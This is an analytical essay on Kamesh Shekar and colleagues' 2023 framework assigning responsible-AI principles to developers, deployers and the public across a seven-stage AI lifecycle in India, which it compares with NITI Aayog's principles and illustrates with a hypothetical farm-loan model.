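# Kamesh Shekar's Principle-Based Ecosystem Framework for Responsible AI

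## The proposal, its authors and the principles India already had

The principle-based multistakeholder approach is a framework for responsible AI that Kamesh Shekar and three colleagues at The Dialogue, a public policy think tank in New Delhi, proposed in 2023. Responsible AI usually refers to efforts to make AI systems safe, fair and trustworthy, and governments, companies and international bodies have published many lists of principles for it. The framework assigns principles from those lists to particular parties at particular stages in the life of an AI system. Some principles apply to AI developers, who build the system, and some to AI deployers, such as banks or hospitals, who use it in their own work. Others apply to the impact population, the authors' term for people who use the system or are affected by its outputs.

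The framework names the parties because one principle can require different things of each. Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues use accountability as their example in *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India*. It may mean better internal processes and board supervision for a developer, and opening its processes to the people affected and answering to them for a deployer. If the principle is only "be accountable", a software company and the bank that buys from it can each assume that the other will do the work.

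Many people had made similar complaints by then. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, thought the published principles were too high-level to offer tangible advice on building AI systems, so they interviewed practitioners. Alayande and Hampton (2023), in *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?*, asked for an outline of the roles that different stakeholders should play. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, still finds that governance efforts often lack enforceable engineering mechanisms across a system's life. These are slightly different problems, since an engineer can have precise instructions that nobody enforces, and an organisation can have a duty without knowing how to carry it out. Shekar and colleagues start with who is responsible for what, then suggest "indicative" actions for each responsible party, a step they call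 operationalisation.

### The authors and their draft

When the paper appeared, Shekar was The Dialogue's programme manager for privacy and data governance, Jameela Sahiba was its senior programme manager for emerging technologies, and Bhavya Birla and Garima Saxena were research associates. Shekar's other work on AI policy includes co-writing a chapter on responsible open-source AI for an Observer Research Foundation (ORF) volume and moderating the panel that Digital Watch covered in *Building the Next Wave of AI*.

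The four wrote the paper for the 2023 conference of the Global Internet Governance Academic Network (GigaNet), which hosts the text on its website. The venue may explain why the introduction treats trustworthy AI as a condition for a trustworthy internet. On 22 September 2023, CFO India (2023) published an article for business readers that presented the same approach and attributed it to "our study".

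The conference text is a draft. Its pages are marked "For internal consumption | Not for Circulation", and its table of contents has two sections numbered 4.2. The discussion of Indian law contains a more substantive error. It applies the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 to AI developers, but two sentences later cites "DPDPB 2022", the earlier bill, for the privacy principles they should follow. The footnotes suggest how this happened, since the authors consulted many of their web sources on 20 June 2023, before Parliament passed the Act, and others in mid-August, after it had. The error doesn't affect the framework's structure, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of any one sentence.

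The Dialogue also had working ties to industry. From January to August 2023 it ran a programme with Meta and ArtEZ University of the Arts, in which 12 Indian companies that use AI tested a prototype framework for consulting stakeholders. Open Loop's *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement* presents the results. The listing for a launch event at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, IGF (2023), has a Meta policy manager as onsite moderator and Shekar as rapporteur. In *The complexity and impact of AI*, The Dialogue's founding director, Kazim Rizvi, presents CoRE-AI, a coalition that the think tank set up with more than 30 members from start-ups, academia, civil society and industry. One of the paper's outside reviewers was an executive at the software company SAS.

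The authors' employer was working with a large AI developer at the time, and such a company could easily welcome a proposal to spread duties beyond developers. None of this is evidence that a company shaped the framework.

### What NITI Aayog had already written

India was not short of principles. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had released a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, after the finance minister asked for one in that year's budget speech. The strategy had the theme "AI for All" and made recommendations under four heads: research, skills, adoption, and guidelines for responsible AI. A consultation draft, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), then listed seven principles. The same seven reappeared in February 2021 in NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), with definitions:

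1. **Safety and reliability.** A system should work as intended, with safeguards, monitoring through its life, and compensation arrangements for unexpected harm.
2. **Equality.** People in the same relevant circumstances should receive the same treatment.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination.** A system should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, or deepen divisions of religion, caste, sex and the like. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable way to complain.
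4. **Privacy and security.** Training data should stay private and secure, with access only for authorised people.
5. **Transparency.** Developers should record how a system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible.
6. **Accountability.** Everyone involved in design, development and deployment should answer for their own actions, assess risks and set up audits.
7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values.** AI should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

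NITI Aayog based this list on the Indian Constitution's right to equality (Article 14), its prohibitions on discrimination (Articles 15 and 16), and the right to privacy that the Supreme Court reads into Article 21. It considered only "narrow AI", meaning systems that solve specific problems. Shekar and colleagues wrote after ChatGPT arrived and had to cover generative systems too.

The second part of the *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) followed in August 2021 and covered how to put the principles into practice. It divided the work among governments, the private sector and research institutions. Governments were to regulate in proportion to risk, fund research, train officials, and write the principles into public procurement. An independent Council for Ethics and Technology would advise ministries and sector regulators. Companies were to consider ethics from the design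 stage onward and could check themselves through internal ethics boards, self-assessment guides and external audits. Universities were to teach AI ethics and review the ethics of their own research. The government could make responsible practices compulsory for high-risk uses, while low-risk uses might need little more than self-regulation.

The August 2021 paper assigned responsibility by sector. A start-up that trains a credit-scoring model and a bank that buys it both count as "private sector", and the chapter on companies gives them a common set of recommendations. If the model rejects the wrong applicants, this division offers little help in deciding which of the two should have acted differently. Satish and Syal recognised the difficulty, noting that many decisions at different stages shape an AI system's output, which makes it hard to assign accountability for any particular harm.

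A NITI Aayog discussion paper of November 2022 applied the principles to a single technology, facial recognition. *Responsible AI Policy*, by CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, lists a discussion paper as the third in the series, after the two papers of 2021. According to *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024), NITI Aayog used facial recognition as a concrete case for its framework, covering the technology's applications and the issues and questions it raises. The November 2022 paper is the NITI Aayog document that Shekar and colleagues cite for its responsible AI principles.

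### Three parties and seven stages

Shekar and colleagues divide by what a party does to or with the system, rather than by sector as Satish and Syal did. They pair this with a seven-stage lifecycle adapted from versions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Stage | Party | What happens |
|---|---|---|
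| Plan and design | Developer | Managers and experts set the system's goals, assumptions and legal and ethical requirements |
| Collect and process data | Developer | Data scientists and engineers gather, check, clean and document the data |
| Build and use model | Developer | Modellers select, train and calibrate algorithms |
| Verification and validation | Developer | The team tests the model on measures such as accuracy and recall, then refines it |
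| Deployment and operationalisation | Developer | The developer pilots the system, checks compatibility and legal compliance, and puts it into production |
| Actual operationalisation | Deployer | A bank, school, hospital, employer or police force procures the system and uses its outputs for decisions or services |
| Direct usage | Impact population | Individuals use the system in daily life |

The stage names can be confusing, because "deployment and operationalisation" is a developer's stage and the deployer only becomes involved at "actual operationalisation", which starts with buying the system. One organisation can also hold both roles, as a bank does when it builds its own credit model. A footnote requires such organisations to follow the principles for both.

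The last row is awkward because the impact population includes both users and people who are only subject to a system's decisions, while the lifecycle has a stage only for users. The authors accept that direct usage does not happen with every AI system, since people do not always operate the software that makes decisions about them. A loan applicant, for example, belongs to the impact population but may never see the model that scores the application.

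### Gas cylinders, and whether everyone else looked only at developers

Shekar and colleagues use a household example to explain why more than one party must be responsible. Even if the manufacturer of a liquefied petroleum gas cylinder takes most of the available precautions, a family that mishandles the cylinder can still cause an accident. Similarly, they argue, even if a developer manages risk carefully, harm can still follow if a deployer misuses the system and the public is unaware. They ask whether developers can answer for deployers' behaviour, and whether holding developers to account is enough.

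The comparison works well for plain misuse, but less well when the fault lies inside the product and the buyer cannot see it. A family can learn to handle a cylinder from a page of instructions, but a bank may have no practical way to discover that a developer's training data left out most rural borrowers. The comparison also has only a maker and a user. The loan applicant is more like a neighbour, who can be hurt by the explosion without touching the cylinder, and it is hard to say what careful handling would mean for someone in that position.

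The comparison supports a larger claim, that most existing work on AI risk management "at the development level" covers only one stakeholder, the developer. Read literally, this is close to a tautology, since work on the development stage will naturally be about developers, but the authors plainly mean something broader. After surveying India, the OECD, the European Union, the United States and Brazil, they conclude that the burden falls too heavily on developers and that other players go undiscussed. Their only citation for the claim about the literature is a web article from the Wharton business school.

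They concede in a footnote that NIST's risk management framework and the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, do discuss the roles of several stakeholders, and that NIST assigns actors different responsibilities depending on their place in the lifecycle. Those are two of the most prominent instruments in the field, so this is a large exception to leave in a footnote. Brazil's bill is another exception. The survey chapter's summary of it mentions governance duties for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, and civil liability for "providers or operators".

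NITI Aayog's papers also count against the claim, because they show that a grid of parties and stages was not a new idea in 2023, even in Indian policy documents. The accountability principle in the February 2021 paper covers everyone involved in design, development and deployment. The paper includes a self-assessment guide for those who "design, develop, procure, deploy, operate, maintain" AI systems, with questions under eight headings, from defining the problem to ongoing monitoring. In an appendix to the August 2021 paper, Satish and Syal describe Chatbots RESET, a World Economic Forum framework for healthcare chatbots that sets out actions for developers, providers and regulators at three stages.

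A narrower version of the claim holds up better. In its guide, NITI Aayog puts its questions to all these parties together and, on the division of labour, tells them to specify roles themselves, for example by writing the vendor's responsibilities into the procurement document. A large hospital with good lawyers can do that, but a small one will probably sign whatever the vendor sends. Shekar and colleagues usefully add to what NITI Aayog had published by offering a default division that does not depend on the contract, across many uses of AI and with India in mind.

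However, the framework does little to reduce developers' responsibilities. It assigns them five of the seven stages, and the paper devotes about eighteen pages to their action points, compared with four for deployers and roughly one for the public.

The bigger departure is giving the public any duties at all. Satish and Syal had included the "impacted stakeholder" in a chart of training needs, and suggested teaching that person about their rights, the capabilities and limits of AI, and how to complain. Shekar and colleagues write of the impact population's "duty towards making AI trustworthy and safe". Their main reason is that people can help to spread generative AI's errors, for example by passing a chatbot's false answer on to friends. That is a fair point about people who use chatbots, but it leaves the loan applicant with no duty to perform.

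## How the framework traces harm to developers, deployers and the public

Before assigning any duties, Shekar and colleagues try to establish who causes the bad outcomes of AI systems. They choose five such outcomes, list the causes of each in a table, and link every cause to a party and a stage of the lifecycle. Their reasoning starts by distinguishing impact from harm, two words that most people use interchangeably.

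### Impact and harm

The framework defines an impact as a measurable outcome that helps people gauge the damage a system could do, and harm as the actual damage. Its examples of impacts are error rates, such as how often a system gives inaccurate information or whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects 5% of urban applicants and 20% of rural ones. The gap between those rates is an impact, and a tester can measure it before any bank buys the model. Harm occurs when a bank using the model denies a loan to a farmer who would have repaid it.

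The definition comes from *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, in which Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied how impact assessment works in other fields. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much more polluted a river will be if a project goes ahead. Polluted water can make people ill and ruin their crops, but the assessment doesn't measure those harms. Impacts are therefore proxies for harm, and they can miss most of it. In 2018 Facebook and a consulting firm assessed the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report listed effects on rights such as security and privacy but left out the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

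For them, impact and harm differ in kind, because an impact is a measurement and a harm is something that happens to people. This distinction doesn't depend on who caused the damage, and designers, operators and maintainers may all have to answer for it. Shekar and colleagues begin with the same distinction but gradually replace it with another, in which, roughly, developers produce the impact and deployers turn it into harm. They argue that a system's errors lead to real-life harm only when deployers act on them blindly. For example, a false prediction creates an impact, and a deployer causes harm by using it to decide somebody's eligibility. For generative AI they add the public, who can cause harm by sharing false output.

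This second version is convenient for dividing duties, and it suits systems that feed into a decision, since a credit score hurts nobody until a lender uses it. It works less well when harm doesn't depend on a decision or occurs before deployment. The authors cite a report that Snap's chatbot revealed people's locations, which would invade their privacy whether or not an organisation based a decision on it. They also say that a developer who trains a model on copyrighted work without a contract infringes copyright, which can happen before the system has a deployer.

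Shekar and colleagues also leave out a warning that came with the definition. Metcalf and colleagues consider error rates essential, but argue that an assessment that relies only on such metrics will be ineffective, because it finds only the problems engineers already know how to measure. They want affected communities to help decide what counts as an impact, and an outside body to have the power to demand changes. Shekar and colleagues give only error rates as examples when they define the term, although they later ask developers to consult communities.

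### Exclusion, stage by stage

In the framework, exclusion means that biased outputs shut out people whom society already tends to shut out. The first example is lenders that use education, employment history and social media data to price loans. Some reportedly quoted higher rates to people who had attended colleges for historically disadvantaged groups, or refused them credit.

Harm can start at the planning stage. In a hypothetical example, designers who grew up with patriarchal assumptions might plan a system that leaves women out. At the data stage, the framework distinguishes representation bias from historical bias. Representation bias means that the data contain too little about a group, or too narrow a picture of it. A set of photographs may include plenty of Indian women, but if all of them are wearing ethnic clothes, a model will infer that almost all Indian women dress that way.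 Historical bias means that the data accurately describe an unfair world. Collecting more data can correct representation bias, but it only adds more of the same prejudice when the bias is historical.

Developers can introduce further bias when they build the model. They may choose a poor proxy for what they want to measure, or pursue one goal at the expense of another. Differential privacy, for instance, protects individuals by adding statistical noise, but it can reduce the influence of small groups on the results. Developers may also fail to plan for "human navigators", people who help others through a complicated system such as healthcare. If nobody checks the model's outputs, and the pilot uses an equally skewed benchmark, the deployer receives a biased system that has passed its tests.

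A carefully built system can still exclude people if the deployer uses it for a different purpose, which the paper calls deployment bias. Its example is software built to predict recidivism, meaning whether a person will commit another crime, which courts have used to help set the length of sentences. A developer could have tested those predictions thoroughly without learning how long a person should spend in prison.

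The deployer's staff can also cause harm. One example is a model for predicting school dropout that used race as a predictor. Schools used the model to decide which students should take maths and science, which mostly disadvantaged Black students in the United States. The developer's choice of predictor appears in the table as measurement bias, and the schools' failure to notice the problem as confirmation bias. The two-party analysis works well here because either party could have prevented at least some of the damage.

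In another case the authors cite, a patient could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medical history with her dog's. She tried to correct the mistake, but doctors were afraid to override the system. The authors call this "lack of authority" and assign it to the deployer, because they expect staff to protect themselves unless the organisation protects them and gives them an incentive to make hard decisions. This may be the most useful entry in the five tables, because even a very good system will sometimes hold a wrong record, and a better model would not make doctors more willing to override it.

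Much of this vocabulary comes from earlier work. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, divided the sources of harm into six kinds of bias, five of which appear in the exclusion table. Their later version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, adds a seventh, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) lists as learning bias and which is also in the table. Suresh and Guttag had also already used the sentencing example. Shekar and colleagues do not cite them but do cite an online tutorial on AI bias, so they may have found the terms in a secondary source. Their own contribution is on the deployer's side, where they list five causes and Suresh and Guttag have only the general category of deployment bias.

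The framework uses Suresh and Guttag's terms less precisely than they do. For them, measurement bias involves a proxy, such as using arrests to measure crime, so a model that uses race directly has a different problem. The two papers also place responsibility differently for recidivism tools that overestimate the risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. Shekar and colleagues list this under deployers who treat the software as their single source of truth. Suresh and Guttag trace the uneven errors of one such tool, COMPAS, partly to its input data, such as arrests of a defendant's friends and family. Both explanations can be right, but if they are, the framework should also list the problem under developers.

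### The other four outcomes

False predictions are an odd choice of outcome, because the authors list wrong predictions as an example of an impact. Exclusion is the sort of damage that could follow from them. One cause arises in planning, when developers assume that methods that work for weather forecasting will work without prejudice for crime. Another arises at the data stage, when software sends police patrols mostly to neighbourhoods where disadvantaged groups live. The software's incorrect predictions then go back into the system as data, reinforcing the error. The authors assign this loop to developers, although the police act on the predictions. The only entry for deployers is automation bias, the tendency of staff to trust a computer's answer too readily.

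Developers contribute to copyright infringement mainly by training on protected work and by failing to build in disclaimers and sources. Deployers contribute when they buy a system without checking for either problem, and members of the public when they unknowingly reuse protected text. The authors notice a conflict with their recommendation elsewhere that developers seek more diverse data, since doing so may mean collecting more copyrighted material. But their position on using such material is unclear. In one row they treat training on it without a contract as infringement, while in the next they call using copyrighted content "completely fine" and raise concerns about missing disclaimers.

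The framework's longest list is for privacy infringement. At the data stage, a developer might use training data for purposes beyond the one it collected them for. A deployer that puts facial recognition cameras in a street to track crime will also record everyone who walks past. Members of the public can contribute by typing sensitive information into a chatbot without realising the risk. The example given is a Samsung employee who disclosed confidential company information. That person was presumably at work, so Samsung seems more like a deployer with an untrained employee than a member of the public.

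Information disorder covers both deliberate disinformation and unintentional misinformation. At the building stage, the framework identifies a risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's reactions to its answers. Without safeguards, users could deliberately feed it falsehoods. Deployers face a problem of scale, as social media platforms do when moderating millions of posts. The public can manipulate the system or pass on its errors.

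### Fifty causes

Counting each row of the five tables as one cause gives these totals:

| Outcome | Developers | Deployers | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| False predictions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Copyright infringement | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Privacy infringement | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Information disorder | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **31** | **13** | **6** | **50** |

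Developers account for 62% of the causes of harm, deployers for 26% and the public for 12%. Some causes appear in several tables, but counting each only once gives almost the same shares, with 25 causes for developers, 12 for deployers and 5 for the public. The authors object that other work concentrates too much on developers, but their own analysis suggests that most causes of harm start with developers.

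The count of causes offers some support for the framework's attention to deployers. Developers have five stages and deployers have only one, but that one contains 13 causes of harm, more than any developer stage. Building the model, the developer stage with the most causes, has 10. A regulator who ignored deployers would therefore miss the stage with the most causes overall.

The case for looking at the public is much weaker. The public causes none of the exclusion and none of the false predictions, and two of its six entries describe failures by deployers. Both are called "Lack of Human Redressal" and describe the absence of a person to handle complaints "at the AI deployer end". The exclusion table lists essentially the same failure under deployers, where it belongs. Two deployer entries are also misplaced. They concern a missing human contact through whom deployers could report problems,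 which, according to the text, the developer failed to provide. With these four entries reassigned, developers have 33 causes, deployers still have 13, and the public has 4.

This mistake is strange because people with nowhere to complain are victims of the system's design. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue that accountability policies should give the public standing in court and opportunities to contest the decisions of companies and regulators. On that view, the public is owed a way to complain.

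### The evidence behind the tables

Shekar and colleagues say they chose the five outcomes because these had a "slightly higher" number of reported cases, but they give no numbers. Their footnote cites a 2020 study of AI ethics for the European Parliament and India's official crime statistics for 2021. Much of the two tables on copyright infringement and falsehoods is about generative AI, but both sources cover the years before ChatGPT, so they can hardly show how often generative AI causes these harms.

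Better evidence was available, and readers could have checked it. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) had already analysed 150 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) later covered all 874 incidents then in the database, with two researchers labelling each one independently and resolving disagreements as they went. Such counts have their own biases, since the database depends on public submissions and news coverage. Most of the 150 cases came from the United States, China and Britain, so they would have been a poor guide to India.

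The causes come from what the authors call a "meta-analytic literature review". They don't say how they searched, how many works they read or how they decided what to include. A meta-analysis normally combines the numerical results of many studies, but the paper contains no such calculation. It also doesn't weight the causes, so a missing human navigator is given as much prominence as a data set full of historical prejudice.

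Shekar and colleagues also don't test whether the causes they list produced the outcomes. Suresh and Guttag suggest, with an invented example, that someone might identify a cause by seeing which remedy works. An engineer finds that a smile detector works badly for women, adds more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague tries the same with a hiring model and nothing changes, because the human ratings in the data were themselves prejudiced. Shekar and colleagues describe a very similar hiring model, also based on human-assigned ratings, as a reported case. Their footnote cites an article about Amazon's hiring tool, so it may be based on a real case, but they don't trace that case or any other through the seven stages to see which cause mattered most.

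Shekar's framework states that the causes are not in "water-tight compartments" and that some apply to more than one outcome. The table for false predictions, for example, lists only causes that the exclusion table had not already covered. This is sensible for a first attempt at listing causes, but it limits the tables' use after something has gone wrong. If a bank's model turns away the wrong people, the tables list 13 possible causes across two parties but give no way to work out how much of the damage each party should pay for.

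## What each party is asked to do at each stage

Having listed the causes of harm, Shekar and colleagues list principles meant to prevent them and suggest actions under each. They cite an IBM survey in which about 80% of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business, while fewer than a quarter of their organisations had put the principles into practice. The principles are as follows:

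| Stage | Party | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Developer | Human-in-the-loop, fairness, accuracy, transparency and explainability, governance, legal cognisance, awareness |
| Collect and process data | Developer | Data quality and diversity, fairness, data provenance, transparency and explainability, governance, data veracity, data security, data protection, intellectual property (IP) protection |
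| Build and use model | Developer | Future-proofing, model alignment, fairness, explainability, governance, privacy by design, human-AI interaction, safety, IP protection |
| Verification and validation | Developer | Human-in-the-loop, impact assessment, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, governance, accuracy, awareness |
| Deployment and operationalisation | Developer | The same seven as at verification |
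| Actual operationalisation | Deployer | Human-in-the-loop, impact assessment, accessibility, transparency and explainability, governance, fairness, human autonomy, data security, data protection, capacity |
| Direct usage | Impact population | Awareness, upskilling, responsibility |

The framework has 39 entries for developers, 10 for deployers and 3 for the public. Many entry names recur across stages, but the actions under them change. Suppose, for example, that a start-up builds a model to predict whether small farmers will repay a loan, and a rural bank buys it.

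### Planning the system

At the planning stage, Shekar and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" to mean consulting the people the system will affect, rather than the usual meaning of having a person check its outputs. They want developers to hold continuing, two-way discussions with those people and to work with community organisations. They also recommend a "field scan", a method from philanthropy for finding out what a group needs. The scan could show that AI isn't the answer. In the example, the start-up might learn that farmers earn most of their money after the harvest, so a missed payment in another month is weak evidence of whether they will repay.

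A weakness of consultation is that the developer knows far more about the technology than the farmers do. The Dialogue's *Role of Stakeholder Engagement in Implementing Human-centred AI Principles* acknowledges this imbalance of power and information, and notes that opaque AI systems can make it worse. Shekar and colleagues suggest also asking community groups and field workers, in case people don't recognise a risk to themselves. They see that this could become paternalistic, and want developers to balance it with what people say about their own concerns.

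The most distinctive planning tool is a fairness index with four parts:

- **Pertinence** (the paper has "pertenance"): whether the system is relevant to the people it will affect.
- **Diversity**: how well it can serve different groups among them, especially vulnerable ones.
- **Equity**: whether it can work where power and resources are unequal.
- **Risks**: what discrimination or unfairness people might face.

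The framework asks developers to run their idea through the index before they commit to it, and to look for alternatives if necessary. The index's questions are good, but it has no scale, weights or pass mark. If the start-up found its model highly relevant to farmers but quite risky for women without land titles, the index would not help it decide whether to continue.

India has a more exact instrument in a fairness standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC). As *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) explains, the standard focuses on tabular data and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes. A loan scorer is usually a model of this kind. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, present an open-source tool that applies the standard. An assessor rates the risk of bias in seven areas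 on a five-point scale, chooses fairness measures and thresholds to suit the sector, and then tests the model. The test produces a Bias Index:

BI = √[(1/n) Σ(Mⱼ − M′ⱼ)²]

Here Mⱼ is the model's result on one of n fairness measures, and M′ⱼ is the result of a baseline model that the assessor treats as fair. A Fairness Score then combines the indices for m sensitive attributes, such as race and sex:

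FS = 1 − √[(1/m) Σ(BIᵢ)²]

However, a formula doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Prakash and colleagues tested the tool on the COMPAS reoffending data, comparing a "fair" baseline with a model that used race without a fairness constraint. The gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions was 0.187 for the baseline and 0.106 for the race model. The race model was also closer to zero on the other four measures they reported. Because the index measures distance from the baseline, those five results would give the race model a bias of about 0.2, even though its gaps were smaller.

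The TEC tests need a working model, whereas Shekar and colleagues designed their index to assess an idea. But a five-point rating like the one in the TEC questionnaire would also work at the planning stage and at least let an outsider see how the developer judged each part.

Under accuracy, developers should set acceptable error rates in advance. The start-up might decide that the model must not wrongly reject more than 8% of creditworthy farmers in any district. It would have to estimate its actual rate, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Shekar and colleagues don't suggest limits, which is reasonable for a framework that covers uses as varied as hospitals and chatbots. Under governance, they add that domain experts and community members could observe the planning process, so that the idea isn't judged only by the people who proposed it.

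### Collecting the data and building the model

At the data stage, developers should seek data that represent the relevant population, clean them, and compare them with another database to find gaps. They should also keep provenance records, which trace where the data came from and what has happened to them since. If the start-up's repayment records come from a bank that lent mainly to men with land titles, the provenance record should include that limitation. The start-up could then look for records from women's savings groups before training the model.

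Shekar and colleagues suggest using blockchain to protect provenance records from tampering. It could stop someone from quietly changing an entry, but it can't correct one that was false from the start. They also warn, more usefully, that data produced by an AI system are themselves high-risk, because a model that learns from them can reinforce its earlier mistakes. If the bank lends only to farmers the model approves, the next version will have no repayment records for the rejected farmers.

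When building the model, developers should look for bias in the choice of examples and in the labels people give them. According to the framework, a data set can match the population and still serve some groups badly, because some tasks are harder for those groups. Speech recognition, for instance, is harder for rare accents, so developers may need extra recordings and annotators who know those accents.

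For explainability, the framework mentions LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output. They might show that a farmer's short credit history lowered the score most. For government decisions that affect people's lives and freedoms, such as predicting tax fraud, the framework sets a stricter standard. It recommends models designed to be understandable, because Indian administrative law expects officials to give reasons. A farmer who is refused a loan could also argue that they are owed reasons, but the recommendation covers only government bodies.

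Model alignment means adjusting a model to match human intentions and values. The framework describes doing this by training the model on people's feedback, a method suited to chatbots. A loan scorer mostly learns from repayment records, so for the start-up the closest equivalent is choosing what the model should predict. A model that predicts the bank's profit rather than repayment could favour borrowers who pay a lot in late fees. The alignment entry doesn't specify safeguards against people who deliberately give false feedback.

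The remaining entries cover more familiar engineering tasks. Developers should protect personal data by design, provide backups and an incident plan, and build systems that they can update. They should also choose how closely people will supervise the system. For example, a person might be able to intervene in every decision or only monitor the system as a whole. The paper acknowledges that checking every decision is not always practical.

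### Testing and release

At verification, developers test the model against the limits they set earlier. Human reviewers examine its outputs, and the team tries it under unusual conditions and on different subsets of the data. Suppose the farm-loan model wrongly rejects 6% of creditworthy applicants overall but 15% in one hill district. The model fails the start-up's test, but it would have passed if the start-up had set only a national limit.

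At this stage and the next, fairness appears only as one of several things an impact assessment might measure, even though these are the stages when a developer has a complete model to test. A team working from the list of principles could easily give fairness less attention than accuracy, which is a separate principle.

Before and during release, developers should pilot the system and decide when it must refer a case to a person, for example when the model is uncertain or the decision is especially serious. Another suggested step is red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find how it could cause harm. For the loan model, a red team might act as brokers who have learned which answers raise a farmer's score. Developers may then write a user guide for deployers that describes the problems found in testing.

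The guide is one of the most valuable items in the framework because one party uses it to pass knowledge to another. If the bank learns from the guide that the model is unreliable in the hill district, it can send applications from there to a loan officer. Without the guide, the bank might discover the problem only after rejecting hundreds of people, so the framework should use a firmer word than "may" when it asks for one.

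Under the accuracy principle, Shekar and colleagues also tell developers to fine-tune the model at the release stage, even by changing its network architecture. This action is harder to defend because it could invalidate the tests from the previous stage, and they don't tell developers to repeat those tests.

### What the bank has to do

When buying a system, the bank, as the deployer, should check the start-up's security practices and prefer a system that can explain its decisions. It should also train its staff. It needs consent to collect farmers' data, must use the data only for the stated purpose, and should write its privacy policy in plain language. It should also ask marginalised users whether they can use the application process.

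Once the system is running, the bank should compare outcomes across groups and correct any bias. The suggested corrections include adjusting the algorithm and retraining it with new data, but a small bank may have neither the skills nor the contractual right to do this. The bank can stop using the score in a district where the score works badly, but it will probably depend on the start-up for any further correction.

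The framework relies heavily on people to catch errors. Under it, bank staff should review the model's recommendations before acting on them and have the power to override them. An experiment by EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests that this may not achieve much. Hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system, and they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system had been designed to be fair. The fair system did reduce gender bias, so in this case bias fell because of a better model rather than human supervision. That is a reason to keep most of the responsibility for bias with developers.

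An override also works only if staff are willing to use it, and the doctors in the hospital case were not. The authors think staff who override a model need protection, but the deployer's action points don't provide any. A loan officer who approves a farmer against the model's advice still has good reason to worry if the farmer defaults.

### One principle, two kinds of accountability

Accountability is the framework's example of a principle that changes with the party. A developer's accountability is mainly internal, while a deployer is accountable to the people affected. In the farm-loan case, the start-up's directors should be able to find out who released a model that failed in the hill district. The bank should be able to tell a farmer why it refused the loan, and put matters right if the refusal was a mistake.

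Accountability duties fall mostly under governance and transparency, because the action points have no entry called accountability. Developers should make public commitments with measurable milestones, perhaps set up an ethics committee, and make named people or teams responsible for the results. Deployers should conduct periodic audits and keep an AI registry, a record of data flows, processing and risks. When a system causes harm, they should offer redress, such as compensation or a correction to the system.

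The details don't quite match the example. The registry is meant to help auditors, and the deployer's entries do not require it to publish audits. The clearest publication requirement is at the data stage, where Shekar and colleagues require developers to publish data protection assessments and audit reports. On paper, the start-up therefore has to publish more of its checks than the bank does, although the bank is supposed to answer to the public.

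### What the public has to do

Awareness means understanding what data a system collects and knowing that it can discriminate or produce false outputs. Upskilling means keeping up with AI through research papers, conferences and webinars, and joining public discussions. Responsibility means being careful with sensitive information and checking a claim against several credible sources before sharing it, especially if it agrees with one's own beliefs. Education programmes should include an implicit association test, which tries to measure unconscious bias.

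Asking a chatbot user not to paste in medical records or forward every answer is reasonable, but expecting a farmer who needs a loan to buy seed to read AI research papers is much less so. The farmer may also have no real choice about sharing data, because refusing could mean going without the loan.

*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a qualitative study of 29 financially stressed users of instant loan platforms in India, gives a sense of how such borrowers behave. The users felt indebted to the platforms, depended on them, and worked to fulfil what they saw as their obligations. The study concludes that this imbalance of power can hinder accountability. Twenty-nine interviews can't show how common these feelings are, but they suggest that a borrower could understand an algorithm's faults and still not complain.

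Shekar and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They call help from developers, deployers and government "essential" for both awareness and upskilling, and say that awareness programmes must cater for children, older people, disabled people and gender minorities. This makes the public's duties fairer, but moves most of the work back to companies and the state. The framework doesn't specify who should pay for the programmes, or whether the public still has these duties if nobody provides them.

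### How the list differs from NITI Aayog's

Most of NITI Aayog's seven principles survive in the framework, though often in pieces:

| NITI Aayog's principle | Its place in the framework |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Developers only, when building, testing and releasing the model |
| Equality | Combined with non-discrimination as fairness, for developers at three stages and for deployers |
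| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Part of fairness, with a separate accessibility principle for deployers |
| Privacy and security | Split into data security, data protection and privacy by design |
| Transparency | Joined with explainability for developers and deployers, with a separate entry for data provenance |
| Accountability | No entry of its own; mainly under governance, with redress under transparency |
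| Positive human values | Closest to model alignment, at one stage |

Splitting the privacy principle works well, because the start-up must secure its training data and the bank must explain to farmers what it collects. The seventh principle loses more of its meaning when it is split, because NITI Aayog was concerned with social harmony as well as human values, and training a chatbot on user feedback covers only a small part of that.

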